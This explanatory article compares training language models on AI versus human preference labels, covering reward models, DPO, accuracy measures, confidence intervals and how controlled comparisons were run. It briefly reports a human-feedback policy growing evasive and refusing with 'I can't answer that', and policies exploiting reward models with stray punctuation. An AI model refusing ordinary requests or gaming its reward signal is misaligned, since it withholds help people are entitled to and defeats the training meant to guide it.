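# Comparing RLAIF and RLHF on small preference test sets: accuracy gaps, confidence intervals and what their overlap shows

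## The two training methods and the accuracy measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure but takes the judgements from another language model. Developers use these methods late in training, after a model has learned from large amounts of text, to shape qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as helpfulness, tone and caution. RLHF is now one of several late stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

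Much of the interest in RLAIF comes from its lower cost. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, and Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling. If AI labels trained an equally good model, most of the money spent on human labels would be wasted. A common way to compare the trained models is to set aside some labelled pairs of responses and count how often each model's choice matches the label. With only one or two hundred pairs, it is easy to read too much into the resulting percentages, and several different quantities have similar names.

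### From example answers to a trained policy

Most later work follows the three steps of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to prompts (about 13,000 training prompts for InstructGPT), and a pretrained model learns to predict those responses word by word. The other two steps start from this fine-tuned model.

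In the second step the fine-tuned model generates two or more responses to the same prompt, and a labeller marks the better one. A prompt, two responses and that label form a preference pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

A reward model then learns from the pairs. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(y), for a response y to the given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, connects those numbers to the labels:

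P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. This loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores well below.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score does not change the result. A reward of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable. Accuracy on pairs is a natural measure because it depends only on which response each model ranks first, and this can be compared between models.

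The third step is the reinforcement learning proper. The model in training, now called the policy, writes responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached). The reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become likelier. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

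where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from responses typical of the starting model and becomes unreliable far away from them. A policy that drifts too far can find text that scores well and reads badly. Even with a penalty in place, the summarisers that Lee and colleagues trained often ended their summaries with stray full stops and spaces.

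### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a route that needs no separate reward model. Write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response and p₀(y) for the probability under the starting model. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

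Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Z depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains, for a pair in which A is the preferred response, is the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − β log(p(B)/p₀(B)) )

Ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of pairs can minimise this loss, without sampling from the policy. The term β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) is the policy's implied reward, which is high for a response that training has made more likely than it was at the start. The loss doesn't depend on who chose the label, so DPO works with both human and AI labels, and a comparison of the two label sources can use either training method.

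### When a model supplies the labels

Three different arrangements go by the name RLAIF. Lee and colleagues use "canonical RLAIF" for the one that changes only the labelling. They give an off-the-shelf language model instructions, the prompt and both responses, then read off the probabilities it assigns to answering "1" or "2". The reward model trains on these probabilities as soft labels, such as 0.6 and 0.4. When they swapped the order of the two responses, the smallest of their three labelling models chose the same position both times on 56% of pairs, and the largest on 18%. To reduce this position bias, they query the labeller twice, once in each order, and average the results. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before.

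The second arrangement, direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF), uses neither preference pairs nor a reward model. During reinforcement learning, an AI judge rates each new response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the probability-weighted average of the ten possible ratings, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. This is meant to avoid relying on a reward model that becomes less accurate as the policy's responses diverge from those the model was trained on. But it also leaves no trained reward model to test. One can still check which response in a test pair the judge rates higher, but that measures the judge rather than a reward model trained on its judgements.

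Constitutional AI, developed at Anthropic by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), uses both human and AI preference labels. A model first criticises and rewrites its own responses to harmful prompts using written principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. In the preference stage, a feedback model picks the less harmful of two responses according to a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen, while humans supply the helpfulness labels. The reward model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 AI comparisons, so about 57% of its labels came from a model. Results for Constitutional AI therefore don't isolate the effect of AI labels, and the extra rewriting stage makes comparison with RLHF harder still. Canonical RLAIF, at least in principle, has an exact RLHF counterpart that uses the same pairs with human labels.

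### Four measures on one pair

In one invented test pair, the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A recommends blotting the stain, covering it with salt and rinsing it in cold water before washing. Response B is shorter and recommends a hot wash straight away. A person chose A, so A is the reference label. The numbers in the table are also invented.

| | Response A | Response B |
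|---|---|---|
| AI labeller's probability that it is the better one | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Reward model's score | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Log-probability under the starting model | −40 | −28 |
| Log-probability under the policy after DPO | −38 | −31 |

Labeller agreement is the share of pairs on which the AI labeller's own choice, before any training, matches the human one. Here the labeller favours B, so the pair counts as a miss, and it would count the same whether the labeller put 0.55 or 0.99 on B.

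The preference accuracy of a reward model is the share of test pairs on which it gives the higher score to the response that the reference label prefers. If the reference label prefers response A, and the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the pair counts as correct. This can happen even if the model was trained on labels from a labeller that chose B for this pair, because a reward model fits one scoring function to thousands of labels, and scattered mistakes among them can partly cancel.

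For a DPO policy, preference accuracy compares implied rewards. A response's implied reward is β times the change in its log-probability from the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response, A, by 2 and lowers that of the rejected response, B, by 3, leaving B's log-probability 7 higher than A's. The rewards are 0.2 for A and −0.3 for B, so the pair counts as correct. The policy is still about 1,100 times (e^7) more likely to produce B than A, mostly because B is short and was much more likely before training.

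Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguish these two readings in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They call the comparison of raw probabilities "ranking accuracy", and the shirt pair counts as wrong on that measure. They also derive how far the DPO loss on a pair must fall before the raw order flips. In this example, the loss starts at 0.69, is 0.47 after training, and would have to reach 0.26. The open preference-tuned models they examined scored below 60% on ranking accuracy across a range of common datasets. Anyone who mistook that for implied-reward accuracy would conclude that the training had barely worked. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more useful in practice because the policy generates text from its own probabilities. Here, preference accuracy means implied-reward accuracy, because the implied reward is the counterpart of a reward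 model's score.

Win rate compares newly written answers instead of the fixed responses A and B. Two policies each answer the question about the shirt, and an evaluator picks the better answer. A policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer wins, so 50% means that evaluators like the two policies equally. Interpreting a win rate requires knowing the opponent, which may be the rival policy or a common baseline such as the fine-tuned starting model. Win rate does not always rise with accuracy on fixed pairs. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes how a change to a DPO policy can improve its ordering of the training pairs but shift probability towards poor responses that appear in none of them, so that the loss improves while the win rate drops.

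These quantities can be close enough in value to be confused, but none of them is an estimate of another. For one AI-labelled summarisation system, Lee and colleagues report labeller agreement of 78.0%, reward-model accuracy of 74.2% and a win rate of 71% over the fine-tuned baseline.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Suppose a reward model ranks 75 of 100 test pairs correctly (again an invented result). A different 100 pairs from the same source might have given 71 or 78 correct. The standard error is the standard deviation of the accuracy over many such draws. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs.

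The formula assumes that the test pairs are independent, but pairs taken from the same ranking are strongly correlated. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. A hundred test pairs built from ten prompts would therefore carry less information than a hundred independent pairs.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a rule that, if applied to many test sets of the same size, would produce ranges containing the true accuracy 95% of the time. The true accuracy is the accuracy on an unlimited supply of such pairs. The simplest rule extends the range 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured accuracy, which gives 66.5% to 83.5% in the example. The 95% describes the rule over many test sets, not the probability that the true accuracy lies between 66.5% and 83.5% in this one case,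 though people very often read it that way. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true accuracy, and on small test sets the coverage of a nominal 95% rule can fall below 95%.

The number after a plus-or-minus sign can be either a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that its labellers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. The 95% range is 69.7% to 75.5% if the 1.5 is a standard error, but 71.1% to 74.1% if it is half the width of a 95% interval.

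The accuracy gap is preference accuracy under RLHF minus preference accuracy under RLAIF, in percentage points. If a reward model trained on human labels gets 79 of the 100 pairs right and one trained on AI labels gets 75, the gap is +4. A negative gap would favour RLAIF. Both accuracies have to come from the same kind of model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implied reward with an explicit reward model in five settings where the test data differed from the training data. The implied reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less at worst. Comparing a DPO policy trained on one set of labels with a reward model trained on the other could therefore hide a four-point gap, or produce one when the labels made no difference.

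## What the direct comparisons found

The fullest controlled comparison of AI and human preference labels is still *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which Lee and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind released in 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Human evaluators liked the RLAIF and RLHF policies about equally on two tasks and rated the RLAIF policy as safer on the third, even though the reward model trained on human labels had the higher preference accuracy on all three.

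### How the Google study worked

All the models came from PaLM 2, Google's 2023 language-model family. The policies and reward models used the smallest version, Extra-Small, and the AI labeller was usually the much bigger Large version. For summarization, the data were about 92,000 comparisons that OpenAI had collected from human annotators, each between two summaries of a Reddit post. The other two tasks used Anthropic's dialogue data, with over 40,000 training pairs each. Annotators had picked the more helpful and honest reply in one dataset and the safer reply in the other.

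For each task, Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on PaLM 2's labels for the same training data. They then used each reward model to train a policy with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Both policies started from the same fine-tuned model, which served as the baseline. The two setups were matched much more closely than in most work on AI feedback, although there were some differences. For example, the two summarization reward models started from different checkpoints.

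The human evaluation had about 2,000 rating instances, each a prompt with responses from several policies. Three people rated each instance, which gave around 18,000 ratings of single responses. On summarization and helpful dialogue, raters ranked the responses from best to worst, with no ties allowed. Raters who saw no difference between two responses still had to put one first, and such near-random choices pull a win rate towards 50%, which matters for a claim of parity. On harmless dialogue, so many responses were equally safe that ranking them made little sense. Raters instead judged each response separately as harmful or harmless, and the share judged harmless is reported as the harmless rate.

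Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but dropped it because neither method improved meaningfully on the baseline after they corrected for response length. The published tasks are therefore ones where preference training helped with either kind of label.

### What the evaluators preferred

| Human evaluation | As measured | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
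| Summarization: RLAIF over baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summarization: RLHF over baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summarization: RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF over baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF over baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF over RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless rate: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless rate: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless rate: baseline | 64% | 64% |

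The second column adjusts for length because both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and length can sway human judgement. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters, RLHF summaries 161 and baseline summaries 132. For each pair of policies, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that uses the ratio of the two lengths to predict which response the rater preferred. They then took the predicted win rate at a ratio of one, where both responses are equally long. For the harmless rates, they used the baseline's average length as the common reference.

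In summarization, adjusting for length removes more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline, while the two policies stay two points apart. RLAIF's head-to-head win rate against RLHF falls from 50% to 47%, which would slightly favour RLHF. I would not rely on the 47%, because the shift is large for two policies whose summaries differ by three characters on average. Lee and colleagues also call the method imperfect, since it relies on the regression having learned how length affects preference.

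 The safety result is sturdier, because RLAIF's lead of 12 points in harmless rate becomes 13 after the adjustment.

Lee and colleagues also read the summaries themselves. The RLHF summaries sometimes contained invented details that the RLAIF summaries did not, such as an age of 20 for a writer who never gave one. The RLAIF summaries had more run-on sentences. When annotators blindly ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the scores did not differ significantly, but so few examples provide only weak evidence either way.

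### Which differences passed a significance test

A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the true gap is zero. Lee and colleagues tested most of the unadjusted human results. The gaps between 71% and 73% and between 63% and 64% were not significant, and neither head-to-head rate differed significantly from 50%. RLAIF's harmless rate was significantly higher than those of RLHF and the baseline in two-sided paired t-tests. The paper reports no confidence intervals and no tests for the length-adjusted rates or the reward models' accuracies.

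One p-value allows a rough guess at the uncertainty. In same-size RLAIF, the Extra-Small model did the labelling for summarization instead of the Large one. Its policy beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the Large model did the labelling, and a two-sample t-test gave p = 0.07. A three-point difference gives that p-value with about 1,500 ratings per policy, but because the percentages are rounded, the number could be anywhere from roughly 900 to 3,500. With 1,500 ratings, the two-point gap between RLHF and RLAIF would be compatible with anything from a true lead of five points for RLHF to one point for RLAIF.

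Even that may be optimistic. All the evaluations together had only about 2,000 instances, so a figure near 1,500 suggests that the test counted the three raters' verdicts on each instance separately. Those verdicts are not independent, since the raters' agreement was between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

The paper's other experiments also suggest how much these win rates vary. RLAIF with the same labelling prompt beat the summarization baseline 71% of the time in the main results and 67% in a separate experiment on prompts. RLHF scored 73% in the main results and 74% in an experiment on mixing human and AI labels, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 61% to 67%. These shifts of four and six points are larger than the two-point gap between the methods, whether the policies or only the ratings were new.

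### The reward models' accuracy

Lee and colleagues measured preference accuracy on held-out pairs with human reference labels.

| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | Accuracy gap | Human evaluation of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 79.3% | 74.2% | +5.1 | RLAIF wins 50% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | +8.2 | RLAIF wins 52% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | +2.4 | Harmless rate 88% for RLAIF, 76% for RLHF |

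Human evaluators did not favour RLHF on any task, even though its accuracy was higher on all of them. In helpful dialogue, where the accuracy gap was widest, they chose the RLAIF policy's response slightly more often than the RLHF policy's.

The reliability of the gaps depends on the number of test pairs, which Lee and colleagues do not report for each accuracy. Each dialogue dataset came with about 2,000 test pairs, and they assigned two-thirds of them to validation and one-third to testing. If the dialogue accuracies come from one of those parts, they are based on about 1,300 or 670 pairs, and each has a standard error between 1.2 and 1.8 points. The 8.2-point gap is large relative to those errors, while the 2.4-point gap could plausibly be noise. For summarization, they do not report the size of the held-out set of human preferences.

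On a test set of 200 pairs, the summarization gap would amount to only ten pairs and the harmless-dialogue gap to five. Each accuracy would have a standard error of about three points.

Lee and colleagues consider it natural that the human-trained reward model scored higher, since it learned from labels drawn from the same distribution as the test labels. They conclude that accuracy correlates with a reward model's usefulness but may not reflect it well, and that the real test is to train a policy with the reward model and have people evaluate that policy.

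In same-size RLAIF, the small labeller agreed with the human labels on only 62.7% of pairs. The reward model trained on its labels reached 66.4% accuracy, 12.9 points below the one trained on human labels, but the resulting policy's win rate over the baseline was only five points below RLHF's. Reward model accuracy puts the three summarization policies in the same order as their win rates (73% for RLHF, 71% for RLAIF and 68% for same-size RLAIF). However, the gaps in accuracy are much larger than the gaps in win rate, and some of the win rates are too close to tell apart.

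Direct RLAIF, with the same small model as judge, beat the summarization baseline 74% of the time and same-size RLAIF 60% of the time. The second result was significant in a binomial test. So a weak labeller could still train a policy about as good as RLHF's, at least when measured against this baseline. Direct RLAIF has no reward model, so reward model accuracy could not have predicted this result.

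### Human and AI feedback in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues' earlier results are often cited as evidence that AI feedback beats human feedback on safety. The researchers compared 52-billion-parameter models using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. Crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two models' responses at each turn. The scores cover 24 snapshots from different stages of training and are based on 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness.

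Over the course of training, the policies trained with AI harmlessness labels became more harmless than those trained on human feedback, with little loss of helpfulness. The policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness had a falling harmlessness score in the later stages. Taken at face value, this is a clearer win for AI feedback than any result in the Google study.

But the human-feedback policy was trained under different instructions from those used in the new comparisons. The crowdworkers who labelled its training data were told only to choose the more harmless response, and Bai and colleagues think this rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the new comparisons, they told workers to prefer a response that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasion. They suspect that the policy's results worsened because it became more and more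 evasive. A separate harmfulness score, from a model trained to predict workers' ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, fits this explanation, because it did not show the policy becoming more harmful during training.

The policies also had different starting points, since only the AI-feedback policies had gone through the rewriting stage, while the human-feedback policies started from a plain pretrained model. The workers who judged the policies came from a different supplier than those who had labelled the training data. All the reinforcement learning runs did use the same set of training prompts. The curves are good evidence for the Constitutional AI procedure as a whole, but Lee and colleagues give the lack of a direct comparison of labels as a reason for running their own.

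Bai and colleagues also report accuracies on a small test set of 438 pairs written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The set combines 221 pairs from earlier work with 217 harder ones that the team wrote because models already scored well over 90% on the old set. They compared a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels with language models that answered each pair as a multiple-choice question. Reasoning step by step helped the larger language models considerably, and the trend suggested that models beyond 52 billion parameters would become competitive with the reward model. This compares AI labellers with a reward model trained on human labels, so it doesn't directly measure the accuracy of a reward model trained on AI labels. At an accuracy of 80%, the 95% confidence interval on 438 pairs extends 3.7 points either way.

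### Comparisons with newer labellers

PaLM 2, the labeller in the Google study, is now an old model, and a stronger one might well shrink the accuracy gap. In that study, agreement with human labels on summarization rose with labeller size, from 62.7% for the smallest to 73.8% for the middle one and 78.0% for the largest. The next step would be to test this by repeating the experiment with a current model. A search for matched comparisons from 2025 and 2026 found none as controlled as the Google study, but it was too narrow to rule one out.

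The nearest candidate is *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025), which keeps the tasks and the labelling method. Lin, Li and colleagues used LLaMA-3.3-70B as the labeller and trained policies from three base models with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o then compared each policy's responses with those of its base model on 1,000 samples. Conventional RLAIF won 80% to 93% of these comparisons, averaged over five runs, with a reported spread of 1 to 4 points. These win rates are higher than Lee and colleagues' 71%, but the opponent and the judge are both different. No policy in the main experiments learned from human preference labels, so they give no accuracy gap or head-to-head rate between RLAIF and RLHF to compare with the older results.

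*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports how often newer labellers agree with human labels on 1,000 test pairs for each of the same three tasks. When Llama-3.1-405B chose between two responses, it agreed with the human label on 72.8% of summarization pairs, 68.1% of helpfulness pairs and 60.3% of harmlessness pairs. When it gave each response a reward instead, agreement rose to 79.3%, 74.3% and 81.6%. The standard error of each percentage is at most 1.6 points, so the 21-point rise on harmlessness is far too large to be sampling noise. A newer labeller is therefore not automatically better, and how it is asked can matter a great deal. These percentages measure only labeller agreement. The paper also trains models, using AI rewards in one setting and a reward model trained on human preferences in another, but it does this to test a new algorithm, not to compare the two label sources.

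Surveys still rely on the Google study because there is no newer matched one. Liu, Shi and Sun cite it to say that RLAIF can match RLHF on tasks such as summarization and dialogue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview from August, cites it to say, more cautiously, that RLAIF can be competitive in some settings. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) keeps the study's statistical wording, saying that evaluators showed no significant preference on summarization and helpful dialogue.

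Other surveys are less precise. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes RLAIF's performance as comparable or even superior to RLHF's, without specifying which description applies to which tasks. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 53% win rate for RLAIF over RLHF on summarization with a PaLM 2 model, whereas Lee and colleagues report 50%, or 47% after adjusting for length. It also attributes RLAIF's strength to the greater consistency of AI labellers, an explanation that the Google experiment did not test.

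## Keeping everything but the labeller equal

When a reward model trained on human labels beats one trained on AI labels, the labels are only one possible reason. Liu, Shi and Sun treat RLAIF as a substitution of a model's preference probabilities for people's. The causal question is how much preference accuracy changes when a researcher makes that substitution and nothing else:

accuracy gap = A(human labels, S) − A(AI labels, S)

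A is the accuracy on the test pairs after training, and S is everything the two training runs should share. If S differs between them, the measured gap mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of that difference. A difference that favours the human-label run raises the gap, while one that favours the AI-label run lowers it and can even make it negative.

### What has to match

| What should match | Which side a mismatch favours | In the study by Lee and colleagues |
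|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The side whose training prompts are more like the test prompts | Same |
| Response pairs | The side whose training pairs are more like the test pairs | Same |
| Number of labels | The side with more | Same |
| Base model | The side with the stronger one | Same |
| Reward model's starting checkpoint | The side whose checkpoint suits the task better | Different for summarization |
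| Optimizer and tuning | The side with the better optimizer or more trials | Same settings |
| Checkpoint selection | The side whose selection rule is closer to the final test | Same rule, partly based on an AI judge |
| Response length | In win rates, usually the side with longer responses | Nearly equal in summarization |

RLAIF and RLHF can easily end up being compared on different kinds of response pairs, because some AI pipelines generate pairs that need no labeller. Lin and colleagues distinguish random pairs, which are two independent samples from the same model, from contrastive pairs, where the prompts steer the model towards one good and one poor response. Random pairs are often close in quality and hard to label, while contrastive pairs are easy to tell apart and get their labels from the prompts. A reward model trained only on contrastive pairs has had little training on responses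 of similar quality, so it would probably do worse on a test set full of them, and a careless reader would wrongly attribute the lower accuracy to the AI labels.

A mismatch in base models can matter far more than a mismatch in whose responses they learn from. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a model learns from preferences between another model's responses. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Mistral 7B won 71.1% after training on pairs that included its own responses and 68.5% after training on pairs that included Llama 7B's instead. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own responses and 47.6% with Mistral's. The standard errors are 1.6 to 1.8 points, so these 2.6-point changes could be noise. With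 either set of responses, Mistral's win rate was 23.5 points higher than Llama's.

The optimizer can matter nearly as much. Sharma and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned Mistral model with either DPO or PPO, using the same response pairs. DPO raised the win rate by 14.4 points, while the best of five PPO configurations raised it by 3.4 points and the worst lowered it by 0.9. They suspect that their small computing budget limited PPO's performance. Still, a team that used PPO with human labels and DPO with AI labels could see an 11-point difference in win rate caused by the optimizer rather than the labeller.

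Using identical settings for RLAIF and RLHF can still favour one of them, since a learning rate that suits one set of labels may not suit the other. The alternative is to give each method the same number of tuning trials and keep its best setting, judged on validation pairs separate from the test set. Reporting results from both approaches would show whether the accuracy gap depends on how the settings were chosen.

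### Two starting points for the reward models

For summarization, Lee and colleagues trained the human-label reward model starting from plain PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and the AI-label one starting from the same model after fine-tuning on Reddit summaries. They also report results with the starting models swapped, so readers can check how much this difference mattered.

| Both reward models start from | Human labels | AI labels | Accuracy gap |
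|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 79.3% | 73.0% | +6.3 |
| The model fine-tuned on summaries | 78.7% | 74.2% | +4.5 |
| Different checkpoints, as in the main results | 79.3% | 74.2% | +5.1 |

The main results use the starting point that worked better for each side. This is defensible as equal effort, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. When both sides use the same starting point, the gap is 4.5 or 6.3 points, depending on which one they share, so the mismatch cannot explain why the human-label model was ahead. On a test set of 200 pairs, the 1.8-point difference between these gaps would be fewer than four pairs.

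A smaller problem with comparing the starts is that the accuracies in the table come from the same held-out human preferences as the headline figures, and the better of two noisy results tends to be a little too high. This bias raises the accuracy of both sides, so most of it should cancel in the gap.

### How the AI labels were tuned

The labelling prompt had a larger effect. For each task, Lee and colleagues tried at least ten prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs from the training data and kept the one whose labels agreed most often with the human labels. The best prompt beat the simplest one by 1.9 points on summarization and 1.3 on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the difference was 2.7 points in the paper's table (69.4% to 72.1%), although the text gives 1.7.

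This selection used no test pairs, but it guided the AI side with several thousand human labels, so a team with no human labels could not have done it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) avoided fine-grained prompt tuning in *RLTHF* for a related reason: a company that fine-tunes models for customers may not be allowed to see all of their data.

In summarization, this kind of selection widened the accuracy gap, although picking the AI labels most like the human ones would be expected to narrow it. A reward model trained on labels from the selected prompt reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for the simplest prompt. The human-label model reached 79.3%, so the gap was 5.1 points with the selected prompt and would have been 1.4 with the simplest. Yet human evaluators preferred the policy trained with the selected prompt over the one trained with the simplest prompt 59% of the time,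 significantly above 50%.

The format of the labels may be part of the explanation. The human labels were all-or-nothing, while the AI labels were probabilities. If q is the label's probability for response A and d is A's score minus B's, the loss on a pair is

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − q. For the pair about the wine stain, the labeller gave A, the better response, a probability of 0.45. When the two scores are equal, the slope is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. Rounding the label to a plain vote for B would make it 0.5, so the mistake would push the scores ten times as hard in the wrong direction. Soft labels should therefore help the AI side wherever the labeller's errors are mostly close calls.

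The selected summarization prompt asked the labeller to explain its choice before answering. After arguing for one summary, the labeller may give it a probability close to 1, which would lose much of the advantage of soft labels. This is a guess that Lee and colleagues do not test. It could be tested by training a third reward model on the same AI labels, rounded to 0 or 1. Soft human labels would also have been possible for summarization, because OpenAI's annotators had recorded how confident they were.

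### Choosing the final policies

The choice of final checkpoint could have changed the win rates but not the accuracy gaps, because it concerns the policies and not the reward models. From each reinforcement learning run, Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints that scored high rewards on validation prompts. They used an off-the-shelf language model to compare the checkpoints' responses with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. They kept the checkpoint that did best on the two checks combined.

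So the RLHF policy had some help from an AI judge, and the RLAIF policy had some from people. This probably made the two policies slightly more alike and moved their head-to-head win rate towards 50%. Which policy gained more is unclear. An AI judge may catch faults that the human-label reward model missed, but it may just agree with a reward model that learned from a similar labeller.

Choosing among checkpoints probably had a small effect. Suppose the true win rates of the four checkpoints had a standard deviation of two points (an invented figure). Always picking the best one would gain about two points over picking at random, and the comparison would be biased only by the difference between the two sides' gains. That bias could matter for win rates of 71% and 73%, but not for harmless rates of 88% and 76%. The manual check could catch only severe faults, since a win rate from 12 examples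 has a standard error of about 14 points.

Length needs different treatment because the labels can affect it. If an AI labeller prefers long answers more than people do, a policy trained on its labels will write longer answers, and that is an effect of changing the labeller. The researcher should fix in advance the length of the training responses and the maximum length of each policy's answers. Adjusting the win rates for length afterwards estimates how the policies would compare if the labels had not changed the length of their answers. Both the adjusted and unadjusted win rates are worth reporting, but only the unadjusted ones measure the full effect of the labeller.

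### When the labeller is stronger than the teacher

Even a perfectly matched experiment compares only one AI labeller with one group of people. A gain from AI feedback may come from the strength of the labelling model, and a developer might have got the same gain by having that model write example answers.

Sharma and colleagues tested this on about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The answers in ShareGPT came from GPT-3.5, but developers commonly used the stronger GPT-4 to supply preference labels. The study separated the two roles, with a "teacher" that wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning and a "critic" that chose between responses.

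The AI-feedback pipeline first fine-tuned each base model on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each of the other 90%, the critic chose between a response from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned model, and DPO then trained the model on these choices. The alternative pipeline only fine-tuned each base model on the teacher's answers to all the prompts. The critic also served as the AlpacaEval judge, with the same prompt template, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences.

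With GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 or Claude as critic, AI feedback improved win rates by more than ten points for some base models, although Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But fine-tuning directly on the critic's answers did as well or better for every base model. When one strong model was both teacher and critic, AI feedback gave little or no benefit over fine-tuning alone. Much of the apparent benefit of preference training came from using a stronger model as critic than as teacher.

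To explain this, Sharma and colleagues simulated a simple choice among 100 actions. The teacher's actions centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher produced higher rewards than learning from preferences between the student's own actions, because those pairs contained almost no good actions to reinforce. The simulation doesn't fully match the experiment, in which one response in every pair came from the teacher.

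The tuning was also uneven, with a search over three learning rates for supervised fine-tuning but a single fixed rate for DPO. This would have favoured fine-tuning, perhaps enough to hide a small gain from AI feedback, but it is unlikely to explain why gains of over ten points nearly vanished when the teacher changed.

The Google study has a version of the same problem. Its summarization baseline was trained on summaries written by Reddit users, and evaluators preferred the RLAIF summaries to those human-written ones 79% of the time and the RLHF summaries 80% of the time. Both kinds of feedback therefore had a lot of room to improve on the baseline. This doesn't bias the comparison between RLAIF and RLHF, since both policies started from the same model, but it makes their wins over the baseline less impressive. The study doesn't include a policy fine-tuned on summaries written by PaLM 2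 Large, the labeller.

Labeller strength cannot be the only explanation, however. In the helpful-dialogue experiment with direct RLAIF, the judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy, and the trained policy still beat that checkpoint 66% of the time.

### Later work on weak teachers and weak labellers

More recent experiments also find that the quality of the example answers matters, but they show that preference training can help without a stronger model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of responses from weaker models. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Imitating weaker responses pulls the model towards their level, but DPO can still improve it by training it on the difference between the better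 and worse response.

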